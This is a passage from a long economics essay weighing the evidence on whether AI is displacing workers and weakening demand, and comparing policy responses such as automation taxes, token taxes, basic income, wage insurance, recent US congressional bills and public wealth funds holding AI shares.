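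Both findings could be right. Graduates who can't get the office jobs they trained for may take other jobs and so not be counted as unemployed. McGrann's argument about spending depends on how much less those jobs pay, which an unemployment rate doesn't measure. A household survey also includes few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest rise in their unemployment.

### Studies that find little effect

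Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots on the job had about the same earnings and hours as those who didn't, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than a few percent. The study measures who uses AI better than most do. But comparing workers can't detect jobs that firms never advertised, and young Americans seem to be missing out on work because of such unadvertised jobs.

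*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues, Yale Budget Lab, 2025) measured how quickly the mix of occupations in the US was changing. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix changed only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived, and the faster change began before ChatGPT. Such a broad measure would detect a collapse of office work, but not a hiring freeze for one age group.

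Federal Reserve economists have since reached similar conclusions. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find small and mixed effects on jobs, mainly among early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the transition to come later. Athreya (2026), in *AI’s Impact on Labor and Hiring*, also calls the effects so far muted. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* goes further, calling it premature to say that AI has harmed any particular group. That seems too cautious now that the gap for young workers has widened for another year, though it is fair to say that harm has not been proven.

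The effects are small partly because most firms don't yet use AI much. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives reported that AI made their firms more productive, mostly by helping them create and sell things and less by cutting costs, which is where McGrann's first turn begins. But executives may play down plans to cut costs, and the productivity gains they perceived were larger than those the economists could measure.

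### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Block's layoffs in February 2026, McGrann's main example, reduced its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. But Block had expanded very quickly during the pandemic, from fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019. Jack Dorsey may have been right about AI coding agents, but the company would have had reason to shrink even without them.

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the reasons American employers give when they announce job cuts. In 2025, employers blamed AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts they announced, or less than 5 percent. In an ordinary month, American employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in total.

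These counts could be too high or too low. A chief executive who overhired, lost customers or needs money for data centres can blame AI and look forward-thinking. The 25 percent jump in Block's shares gave others a reason to copy the explanation. Other employers may keep quiet about AI to avoid a fight with staff or politicians. More importantly, a company that stops replacing people who leave doesn't have to announce it. Since reduced hiring accounts for most of the gap among young workers, layoff announcements are a poor measure of displacement, even when employers are honest about their reasons.

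### Labour's share and consumer spending

In the third quarter of 2025, workers received 53.8 percent of the output of American businesses outside farming, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began measuring it in 1947. The theory predicts that this share will fall, but the decline started around 2000, so generative AI can't have caused most of it.

More recent pay figures suggest that the fall in labour's share has continued. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that average hourly earnings rose by 3.0 percent in the year to November 2026. The number of jobs grew by about half a percent and the average working week barely changed, so total wages rose by roughly 3.5 percent. Prices have been rising by more than 2 percent a year, so labour's share would have fallen if real output grew by more than about 1.5 percent, which is a modest rate. AI could be responsible for some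 of this, but so could anything else that raises profits.

Spending as a whole doesn't look weak. If layoffs had left firms short of customers, the central bank would probably be cutting interest rates to revive demand. Instead, Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reports that economists expect a rate rise despite a jobs report they found confusing. Inflation is the usual reason for raising rates, but it can come from shortages as well as healthy demand. Carollo and colleagues find that data centres have pushed up memory chip prices and that software prices have risen too, enough to raise overall inflation. But AI is currently making some goods scarcer, whereas McGrann's stall requires more goods than people can afford.

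Total spending can hide who is buying. Moody's Analytics estimated that the highest-earning tenth of American households accounted for 49 percent of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 36 percent three decades earlier. If that estimate is right, shops already depend heavily on a minority of customers, as in Citrini's story.

Other economists dispute the estimate because Moody's doesn't observe what people buy. It estimates each group's income and saving and treats the difference as spending. Assuming that a household earning $400,000 saves 10 percent of its income instead of 25 percent raises its estimated spending from $300,000 to $360,000. The government's survey, which asks households what they bought, gives the richest tenth a much smaller share of spending. That figure is probably too low, since rich people are less likely to answer surveys and tend to leave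 out purchases when they do. The true share could still be well below half, and the evidence that it has risen is weaker than the headline estimate suggests.

### Profits and the owners of AI companies

Furman (2026) reports in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that seven companies involved in building AI account for about two fifths of the increase in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release. The seven more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market rose by about half. By these figures, the seven grew from about a seventh of the market to about a quarter. The richest 1 percent hold more than half of the shares that American households own, so much of the gain went to people who were already wealthy.

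This supports the prediction about concentration, though share prices reflect what investors hope for, and the gains could disappear. The gains also don't depend on AI having replaced anyone, since investors may just expect companies to sell a lot of chips and computing power.

The same stock prices offer little support for the prediction about profits. Investors wouldn't have raised the value of other companies by half if they expected automation to ruin most of their markets. But the stock market is a limited test, because many firms in the fragmented industries where Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would look first are small and aren't publicly traded.

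Circular deals also make profits at AI companies hard to interpret. *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, October 2026) describes large cloud-computing companies that invest in AI developers, which then buy computing power from the same companies. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends all of it on the cloud company's services, the cloud company's revenue rises by $10 billion before any outside customer has paid for anything. In October, the International Monetary Fund put the total for such deals at $1.4 trillion, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026).

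### What the investment boom adds

Annual US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion, or 2.5 percent of GDP. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects that the building programme will average 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, which would make it larger relative to the economy than the booms in canals, railways or electrification.

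The data-centre boom has had a surprisingly small effect on American output. Furman estimated it using the Federal Reserve's main economic model. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but he assumes that three quarters of the extra spending went on imports. Imports count towards other countries' GDP, so the extra demand for American production was only about 0.3 percent of GDP. The stock market boom also encouraged shareholders to spend more, which brought the total effect to 0.6 percent. In the model, the central bank responds by raising interest rates, which holds back housing and other investment.

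That estimate seems to conflict with Georgieva's remark on November 16 that the world economy is "standing on one leg, on the AI leg", which Wilkins (2026) reported in *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网, in *IMF敲响警钟* (2026), reports that she spoke at a summit of Southeast Asian countries in the Philippines. Her warning made sense for that audience, because the American imports in Furman's calculation are exports for the Asian countries that make the hardware.

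Georgieva was talking about financial stability as well as growth. The big technology companies are likely to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, and they increasingly borrow the money or lease data centres from other companies that borrow. In her October article, she reports that the largest cloud companies' share of newly issued high-quality corporate bonds rose from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. If AI revenues fell short of investors' expectations, losses could spread to lenders and to foreign owners of American shares.

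In Furman's model, the end of the boom has roughly the opposite effect of the boom itself, so it would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter point in the second. That would be unpleasant but not a recession. But the model isn't designed to capture a chain of defaults, so the estimate is more useful for a gradual slowdown than for the crash Georgieva fears.

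### A bubble and displacement can look alike

An investment boom can make up for displaced workers' lost spending while it lasts. When the boom ends, the economy may fall into a slump that looks like McGrann's stall, even if AI has replaced nobody. As the earlier example of the imaginary country shows, these cases would be hard to tell apart.

In one version, AI has cut labour's share of income to 50 percent, so households spend only 70 percent of income, but firms invest the other 30 percent and output stays at 100. In the other version, labour's share is still 60 percent. Households spend 76 percent of income and firms invest the other 24 percent, but some of that investment goes into AI projects that will never earn back their cost. The boom then ends in both versions.

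| | Displacement hidden by a boom | Bubble without displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | 50% | 60% |
| GDP during the boom | 70 + 30 = 100 | 76 + 24 = 100 |
| GDP after investment falls by a fifth | 56 + 24 = 80 | 60.8 + 19.2 = 80 |
| GDP once firms invest 24 again | 80 | 100 |

The first number in each sum is consumption and the second is investment. In both countries, output falls by the same amount, workers lose jobs and shops lose customers. But the country that had a bubble recovers when investment returns to normal. Normal investment is no longer enough for the other country to recover, because the workers who used to buy the rest of the output have permanently lost income.

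In a slump, labour's share of income could help show whether the cause was a bursting bubble or AI displacing workers, though in real recessions it also moves for other reasons. The kinds of jobs lost would be better evidence. A bursting bubble would first hurt chip companies, electricians and builders, and then everyone else, whether or not AI could do their work. Displacement by AI would keep hitting clerks and programmers in particular, and employers wouldn't rehire them when sales recovered.

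Furman's figures suggest that the AI boom isn't currently hiding a very large loss of demand. If the boom adds only 0.6 percent to GDP, it can't be offsetting a shortfall of several percent, although government borrowing could be offsetting more. Some investment outside AI has weakened. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, and factory construction has dropped by 22 percent in a year. Firms might be building less because they expect fewer customers, but higher interest rates are a simpler explanation, and the AI boom helps to raise those rates.

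A crash could be mistaken for AI displacing workers, but it could also cause that displacement. Bankrupt owners would sell their data centres cheaply, and the new owners could charge less for computing power. Employers could then buy AI for less just when a recession made them most eager to cut costs. So neither the burst bubble nor the slump that followed would show whether McGrann is right.

### Forecasts

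Unemployment has fallen since Amodei made his forecast in May 2025, but the forecast period has more than three years left. The evidence better supports the direction of his warning about entry-level office jobs. Young people's employment in work exposed to AI is falling, though so far by much less than half.

Others expect the change to take much longer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will probably keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

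Baslandze and colleagues found shallow adoption, which supports this view. If it is right, more of the adjustment could happen through retirement and young people choosing other careers, as it did when Americans left farming. McGrann would reply that competition forces firms to hurry. The gap for young workers grew by four percentage points in less than a year, so organisations have not been too slow to change their hiring, even if most have changed little else.

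Georgieva expects AI to add perhaps half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. That would be a large gain in productivity but much less than in Korinek and Suh's faster scenarios. The forecast is about output, so it could come true whether the economy keeps its workers or gradually replaces them.

### Readings to watch

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that tracks employment every month by age and exposure to AI. Together with the official figures, the dashboard should give an early sign of whether the trouble is spreading beyond young workers.

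| Reading | Latest | Would support the theory | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | No comparable gap (June 2026) | A gap opens and firms dismiss people as well as hiring fewer | No gap even after most firms use AI heavily |
| Workers aged 26 to 30 in exposed jobs | Much smaller differences than at 22 to 25 (June 2026) | The gap follows today's young workers as they age | They catch up within a few years |
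| Share of adults working or looking for work | 61.8% (November 2026) | A steady fall that ageing and immigration can't explain | Stable as AI use spreads |
| Labour's share of business output | 53.8% (third quarter of 2025) | A faster fall, mainly in industries that use AI most | Stable or rising in those industries |
| Inflation and interest rates | Inflation above target, rate rise expected (December 2026) | Both drop while output per worker rises | Neither drops much after the building boom ends |

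The theory contains two forecasts, so the indicators need not all move together. Falling inflation, falling interest rates and idle capacity would be signs of a stall. A quick drop in labour's share of income while GDP and profits kept growing would be a sign of growth without people.

Evidence about what displaced workers earn next would be even more useful. If people who lost office jobs to AI were earning nearly their old pay again within two or three years, that would be strong evidence against the theory, however many layoffs companies announced. A lasting drop in earnings of 40 or 50 percent would be worse than what Pennsylvania's factory workers suffered.

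## Taxes and transfers that could keep income and demand up

If AI causes lasting income losses, governments can try to slow layoffs or replace lost wages. McGrann wants a tax on automated labour. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compared six policies in a model where firms lose customers by automating jobs, and they argue that only such a tax would stop firms from automating too much.

### Six policies and the over-automation gap

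In the seven-firm example, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks instead of the 35 percent that would maximise joint profits. Each automated task saves the firm 0.70 and loses it 0.05 in sales, but costs its rivals 0.30. If the government charged the firm that 0.30, or ℓ(1 − 1/N), for each automated task, the firm would stop at 0.70 − 0.05 − 0.30 = 0.35, or 35 percent. Economists call a charge equal to the harm done to others a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou.

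Applied to the same example, the model's formulas give these results:

| Policy | Version | Over-automation gap |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | | 30 points |
| Retraining | Displaced workers recover 60% of their pay instead of 30% | 17 points |
| Profit sharing | Workers receive half of all profits | 29 points |
| Agreement among firms | Four of the seven keep to it | 15 points for those four |
| Basic income | Any amount | 30 points |
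| Profits tax | Any rate below 100% | 30 points |
| Automation tax | 0.30 per task | None |

Profit sharing does little because workers spend only half of what they receive on the industry's product, and most of that spending goes to rival firms. Even if workers received all the profits, the gap would be 26 points. The agreement looks better than profit sharing, though each of the four firms would earn more by breaking it.

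A profits tax doesn't change how much a firm automates, because it takes the same fraction of profit at every level of automation. With a 40 percent tax, the extra profit from automating 65 percent of tasks instead of 35 percent shrinks from 0.045 per task to 0.027, but the firm still gains by automating more. This assumes firms can deduct all their costs, including what they spend on AI. A universal basic income (UBI), an equal and unconditional payment to everyone, doesn't change the firm's choice either, because recipients buy as much from a firm that automates as from one that doesn't.

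Whether the automation tax is good for both firms and workers, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present it, depends on who gets the revenue, which is 0.105 per task. If the government returns it to firms, their gain from AI rises from 0.016 per task to 0.061. If displaced workers receive it and spend half of it on the product, firms recover only about half of the tax and end up slightly worse off than with no tax. This version helps workers most, raising their average income from 0.545 per task to about 0.85, but it gives firms a reason to oppose it.

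### What the comparison leaves out

The comparison covers only how much firms automate. A policy can fail this test and still prevent poverty or a slump. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider a basic income a useful addition to the tax.

In the imaginary country described earlier, total spending fell 6 short of income when labour's share dropped from 60 percent to 50. If the government took 10 from owners and gave it to workers, workers would spend all of it, whereas owners would have spent only 4. Consumption would therefore rise by 6, which would eliminate the shortfall. Firms would still have as much reason to automate as before.

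The automation tax would leave many people poorer. It is designed to bring automation to the level that maximises profits, where workers' average income in the example is still a quarter lower than before AI. The tax would also double the price of AI, adding 0.30 per task to a cost of 0.30. If spending lost in one industry partly reappears in others, the right rate for a whole economy would be much lower.

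### Other reasons for taxing automation

Most economists who have calculated a rate for a tax on automation put it below 10 percent, and their reasons are unrelated to businesses losing customers.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) argues for a temporary robot tax to help people in routine jobs. The government can observe what people earn but not what skills they have. If it gives generous help to anyone with a routine worker's income, an engineer could work a few hours a week, earn that income and collect the help too. A robot tax raises routine workers' pay relative to engineers' pay, which makes this less tempting and lets the government be more generous. The tax should end once the people who chose routine work before the robots came have retired, because permanent protection would discourage young people from learning other skills, but later governments would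 be tempted to keep it.

Bill Gates supports a robot tax for another reason, to replace the taxes that displaced workers used to pay. Rebelo and colleagues disagree, because automation in their model raises output and total tax revenue.

Costinot and Werning also want to limit inequality, but in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* they calculate a robot tax from evidence on how robots have changed wages at different income levels. That evidence includes a finding that one more robot per thousand workers lowered American wages by about 0.4 percent between 1990 and 2007 (Dizikes 2022, *Should we tax robots?*). Werning says people who want a steep tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". The best rate may fall as robots spread, even while inequality rises, because each additional robot then changes wages less.

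*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) makes a case for taxing automation even if the government doesn't care about inequality. Displaced workers may expect to earn more after retraining, but banks won't lend them much against that future income, so they have to cut their spending until then. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. In the paper's model, the best tax increases the time needed to complete half of the automation from 16 years to 22.

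| Proposal | Rate | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | 100% of AI's cost in the seven-firm example | Shrinks as displaced workers recover their income |
| Rebelo and colleagues | 5.1%, 2.2% and 0.6% in successive decades | Zero after 30 years |
| Costinot and Werning | 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value | May fall as robots spread |
| Beraja and Zorzi | About 5%, rising to 7% within a decade | Near zero after 25 years |

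The gains are also small. In Beraja and Zorzi's simulation, displaced workers receive a benefit equivalent to a 0.8 percent rise in their consumption, while other workers and later generations lose slightly. Wage supplements worth about $20,000 per displaced worker would help them as much, but Beraja and Zorzi note that these would cost far more than the United States has budgeted for similar programmes.

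The lower three rates in the table come from research on machines that replace routine workers, who tend to earn less than average. AI threatens many well-paid office jobs, so a tax designed to reduce inequality might protect programmers and raise prices for everyone else. Beraja and Zorzi's reason applies better to AI, since a dismissed programmer with a large mortgage also can't borrow against a future salary.

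Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz favour taxes that steer inventors away from replacing workers and towards tools that make workers more productive, because redistribution has costs. If the winners from a new technology could compensate the losers at no cost, there would be no reason to hold back anything that raises output. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) note in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that steering technology no longer helps workers once machines have made most labour nearly worthless, and that the government then has to rely on taxes and transfers.

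### Defining, moving and slowing automation

Any charge per automated task requires counting those tasks. This is easy when a company replaces a hundred clerks with AI. A start-up that never employed clerks has replaced nobody, yet it may take the first company's customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax authorities could use payroll records and audits of what firms buy, which would detect automation at the first company but not at the start-up.

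Taxing AI use directly avoids this problem. A government could tax tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. But the tax would fall on a nurse who uses AI to write up her notes as well as on a firm that uses AI to replace nurses.

Firms could also move the work abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose international agreements or a charge on imports, like those some governments have designed for carbon. Customs officers can weigh a shipment of steel and estimate its emissions, but they would find it much harder to tell how much AI a foreign company had used to write software or answer a customer's call.

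How much growth a tax on AI would sacrifice depends on its rate. A 5 percent tax would stop a firm from installing AI that costs 98 percent of the wage, because the tax would raise that to about 103 percent. The firm would still install AI that costs 30 percent of the wage. A small tax would therefore mainly block Acemoglu's "so-so" automation, which adds little to output. It would save few of the jobs threatened by very cheap AI, and a tax high enough to save those jobs would give up large gains in productivity.

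### Whether taxing capital would hurt workers

Governments could tax the people who own the machines instead of taxing automation itself. Trammell and Patel propose a progressive global tax on capital as almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht replies that such a tax would hurt workers for as long as production still needs them. If savers want a return of 3 percent a year after tax, they respond to the tax by saving less until machines are scarce enough to earn that return. Workers then have less equipment, so their wages fall. A global tax would keep capital from moving to tax havens, but people could still save less.

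How much workers lose depends on how fast capital wears out. Suppose output is 100, workers receive 60 percent of whatever the economy produces, and the government takes half of all returns after depreciation. Savers who want 3 percent after tax must then earn 6 percent before tax.

| | Long-lived buildings | AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost each year | 2% | 30% |
| Yearly return needed without the tax | 5% | 33% |
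| Yearly return needed with the tax | 8% | 36% |
| Total wages (60 before the tax) | 44 | 57 |
| Tax revenue | 11 | 3 |

A tax on buildings leaves workers worse off even if they receive all the revenue. With a tax on AI hardware, the revenue roughly makes up for the fall in wages. Albrecht himself uses the 30 percent depreciation rate, so his argument is weaker for AI than for most other capital, though workers in the example still gain nothing from the tax.

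The example uses Albrecht's assumption that savers will not accept a return below 3 percent. Rich owners who want wealth for its own sake might keep saving at lower returns, and a tax would then take more from them and less from wages. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* supports Albrecht's view that taxing capital can hurt workers, but suggests that the effect is small. Workers in its model do best if the government lowers capital taxes while automation is under way, but they gain only 0.7 percent, measured in consumption, while entrepreneurs gain 21.6 percent. In the long run, workers who can vote on taxes choose to tax capital more heavily than labour to pay for a partial basic income.

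Some profits are safer to tax. Economists call any return beyond what was needed to attract an investment "rent". If a company would have built a data centre for a 10 percent return and its market power brings in 40 percent, the government could in principle tax the extra 30 percentage points without losing the data centre. Korinek and Lockwood recommend heavy taxes on rents, but they acknowledge that a high return may just be the reward for a risk that paid off.

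### Raising money when wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood mainly ask where tax revenue would come from if wages became a small part of income. They would rely mostly on taxing consumption in the first stage they describe, when people do little of the work but still consume most of what the economy produces. A 25 percent sales tax has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on existing wealth, because both reduce what people can buy by a fifth. Unlike a tax on capital income, a sales tax doesn't penalise people for waiting to spend.

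A token tax fits this plan if it applies to consumers. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses, because taxing what firms use in production makes the economy less efficient. That exemption would defeat the purpose of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax, since firms lay off workers when they use AI in production. A government therefore has to decide whether it wants a token tax to raise money or to slow automation.

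Consumption taxes also collect little from owners who reinvest nearly everything, and Trammell and Patel expect those owners to end up with most of the wealth. Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing AI systems' capital directly at a more distant stage, when autonomous systems own or absorb most resources and little of the output reaches people. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent a year. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to grow.

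### Cash payments and what the trials found

Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of GDP. Much of that money would go to people who pay it back in tax. A negative income tax, like the one in Wenger's simulation, can give everyone the same final income with smaller sums changing hands. Suppose a basic income of $12,000 a year comes with a 30 percent tax on earnings. Someone who earns $20,000 pays $6,000 and receives $12,000. A negative income tax would pay that person $6,000, and would pay nothing to someone who earns $40,000. In practice, the two differ after a layoff, when a basic income keeps arriving but a negative income tax adjusts only once officials learn that the person's income has fallen.

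The largest recent American trial came from OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to fund. It randomly chose 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, and another 2,000 to receive $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that, compared with the $50 group, people who received $1,000 were 2 percentage points less likely to work and worked about 1.3 hours less per week. They earned about $1,500 a year less in income apart from the payments, and spent about $310 a month more, mainly on food, rent and transport. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but both effects then faded.

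In a German trial, just over 100 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years, beginning in 2021. They kept working about 40 hours a week, as the comparison group did, and were more satisfied with their lives. In a group that small, a change of an hour or two could easily have gone undetected. In older American experiments with a negative income tax, between 1968 and 1982, husbands cut their hours by roughly 5 to 10 percent and wives by more.

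These trials give fairly good evidence that a modest payment doesn't make most people stop working, but we can learn little from them about how a permanent national scheme would affect the economy. Nobody in Texas or Illinois paid higher taxes to fund the OpenResearch payments, and a thousand recipients spread over two states are too few to change rents, prices or wages. Recipients also knew that the money would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep a job. More importantly, they had jobs to keep or to look for, while the dead economy theory is about people who want work and can't find it.

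An experiment in Kenya came closer to testing the effect on demand. Dennis Egger and colleagues studied one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,000 poor households across 653 villages. At their peak, the payments equalled more than 15 percent of the local economy. Neighbours who received nothing also became better off, and each dollar added about $2.50 to local output, with hardly any inflation. Cash can evidently revive sales where businesses have spare capacity. But the money came from foreign donors. If a country taxed its own residents to fund the payments, those residents would spend less, as in the example where moving 10 from owners to workers added only 6.

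### Insurance, guaranteed jobs and shorter hours

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. Unlike a basic income, it would narrow the over-automation gap in the seven-firm example, because it raises the income replacement rate. It also rewards people for going back to work. The United States had a small version for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade. It covered half the difference in pay, usually up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified found jobs sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the extra taxes they paid covered the programme's cost.

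Wage insurance would do much less for the product manager in Citrini's story, whose pay falls from $180,000 to $45,000. Half of her loss is $67,500 a year. It also helps only people who find another job.

A job guarantee, in which the government offers work to anyone who wants it, addresses McGrann's objection that money can't replace the purpose people find in work. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues compared work with cash among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Some received paid work, some received the same amount of cash without working, and a comparison group received a small fee. Work improved people's psychological well-being much more than cash did, and two thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. People in a refugee camp have little else to do, so the benefit of a job may be smaller elsewhere.

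The Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl has offered a guaranteed job to its long-term unemployed since 2020. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had more income, more structure in their days, more social contact and a stronger sense of shared purpose, but no better physical health. These findings support McGrann's objection, but the objection is a reason to add something to cash payments and doesn't show that people would be better off without them.

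A guaranteed job costs more than an equal cash payment because it also requires supervision and materials. If AI could do the work better, the job might also feel pointless. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, which found that governments should require work in exchange for payments only if work benefits people in ways they don't take into account themselves. Otherwise, people could take the money and find their own purpose, as many retired people do.

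Shorter hours would share out the remaining work. If AI took over a fifth of all work, a four-day week could in principle avoid layoffs. At the same hourly pay, total wages would still fall by a fifth, but the loss would be spread across all workers instead of falling only on those laid off. At the same weekly pay, each hour of work would cost employers 25 percent more, giving them another reason to automate. In the seven-firm example, a wage increase of that size raises automation from 65 percent of tasks to 89 percent. France cut its standard week from 39 to 35 hours around 2000 without a comparable cut in monthly pay, and Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá found no significant effect on total employment.

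### Bills in Congress

American lawmakers proposed several versions of these policies in the second half of 2026. The closest to an automation tax is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which three House Democrats introduced in August. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that large AI companies would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is greater. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 percent. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the money would create jobs in construction, child care and elder care through grants to states, cities, unions and others. The bill would not guarantee everyone a job.

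Casar also expects the tax to save jobs by making automation less attractive, but that effect would be tiny at the starting rates. If AI companies passed a 3 percent tax on to their customers, it would add 0.009 to the cost of a task in the seven-firm example and narrow the gap from 30 points to 29. The tax would raise $3 billion from each $100 billion of AI revenue, enough to fund 50,000 jobs at $60,000 each. If the AI boom collapsed and unemployment rose, the automatic increase would raise the tax on AI companies just as they were failing, whether or not AI had displaced anyone.

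The bill also faces the problem of definition. When a company runs a model whose weights anyone can download, there may be no seller to tax. The company would then owe the tax only if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs, and officials would have to establish that it did.

In September, Senator Mark Kelly introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), it would tax digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms, and put the money into a fund that starts with $30 billion. Taxing excess profits comes close to Korinek and Lockwood's advice on rents. The bill would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of former wages for 26 weeks. This would help greatly in the first half-year, but it would replace only about 6 percent of a person's former pay over six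 years. Displaced workers in Pennsylvania were still earning 25 percent less after six years.

Senator Ron Wyden followed in October with two proposals. One would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and let them last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Unemployment is now 4.0 percent, so AI could ruin several occupations without triggering the longer benefits. Unemployment insurance also normally requires a work history, so it does little for young people whom firms never hire, the group for whom evidence of harm is strongest so far. Wyden's other proposal would impose an excise tax on data centres and exclude them from certain tax breaks (Bramwell, 2026, *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*). Korinek and Lockwood would object to the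 tax because it discourages investment, but they would have less reason to object to ending the tax breaks, since generous write-offs combined with deductions for interest can amount to a subsidy.

Senator Bernie Sanders would instead have the government take shares in AI companies, which concerns ownership more than taxes. Bipartisan bills are more modest. One would help people who still have jobs by giving companies a tax credit for 30 percent of what they spend on training workers to use AI, up to $2,500 per employee. Another would require better federal records of layoffs in which AI played a substantial part. Those records would be useful for any automation tax, but they would leave out jobs that firms stop filling.

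## Ownership, competition and political safeguards

Taxes and transfers leave AI companies with their present owners, who can lobby to lower the taxes later. Other proposals would change who owns the companies, how many compete, or how much political influence they can buy. Some of these proposals work against each other. For example, cheaper and more widely available AI makes it easier to replace workers.

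### How Alaska and Norway share oil money

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution so that at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties go into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may invest the fund's principal but not spend it. The fund holds more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident, and the legislature can draw about 5 percent of its average value each year. The state uses part of that draw to pay every resident an equal dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend hasn't reduced the share of Alaskans with jobs, though more of them work part-time.

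Alaska's constitution protects the state's Permanent Fund but not the dividend it pays residents. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. By 2025 dividends made up less than a fifth of the yearly draw from the fund, and most of the rest paid for public services.

Norway puts all of the state's net oil income into its fund and pays citizens no dividend. Parliament may spend about 3 percent of the fund a year through the ordinary budget, which comes to roughly $9,000 per citizen. The central bank invests the money entirely abroad and may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any listed company. These rules keep politicians from running companies through the fund, but owning shares can still influence government policy. In November 2025 parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions, partly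 because they might have forced it to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

Many other governments have such funds. Fortune (2026) notes that Texas and New Mexico have spent the money from theirs mainly on education. But most of the well-known funds began with oil or minerals that the state already owned or had the right to tax heavily. Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are a very different kind of asset. Their shares already belong to somebody, and their value depends on engineers who can leave and models that soon become obsolete.

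### Public shares in AI companies

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (first published April 2026) offers ideas that the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory". One is a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and in other firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI does not say where the shares would come from. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, points to an earlier suggestion from Altman that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their value every year. If the fund never sold any shares, it would own 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after about 27.

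According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Senator Sanders's June bill would take a half stake in AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales through a one-time tax, payable in stock. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from their AI business. A seven-member commission, chosen by the president from names Congress provides and confirmed by the Senate, could vote the shares against decisions that would cause widespread job losses.

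Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told Sanders he also wanted the public to own shares but couldn't support 50 percent. He later suggested 5 percent from every leading lab. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would take part. It also reported that OpenAI suggested this days after the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model.

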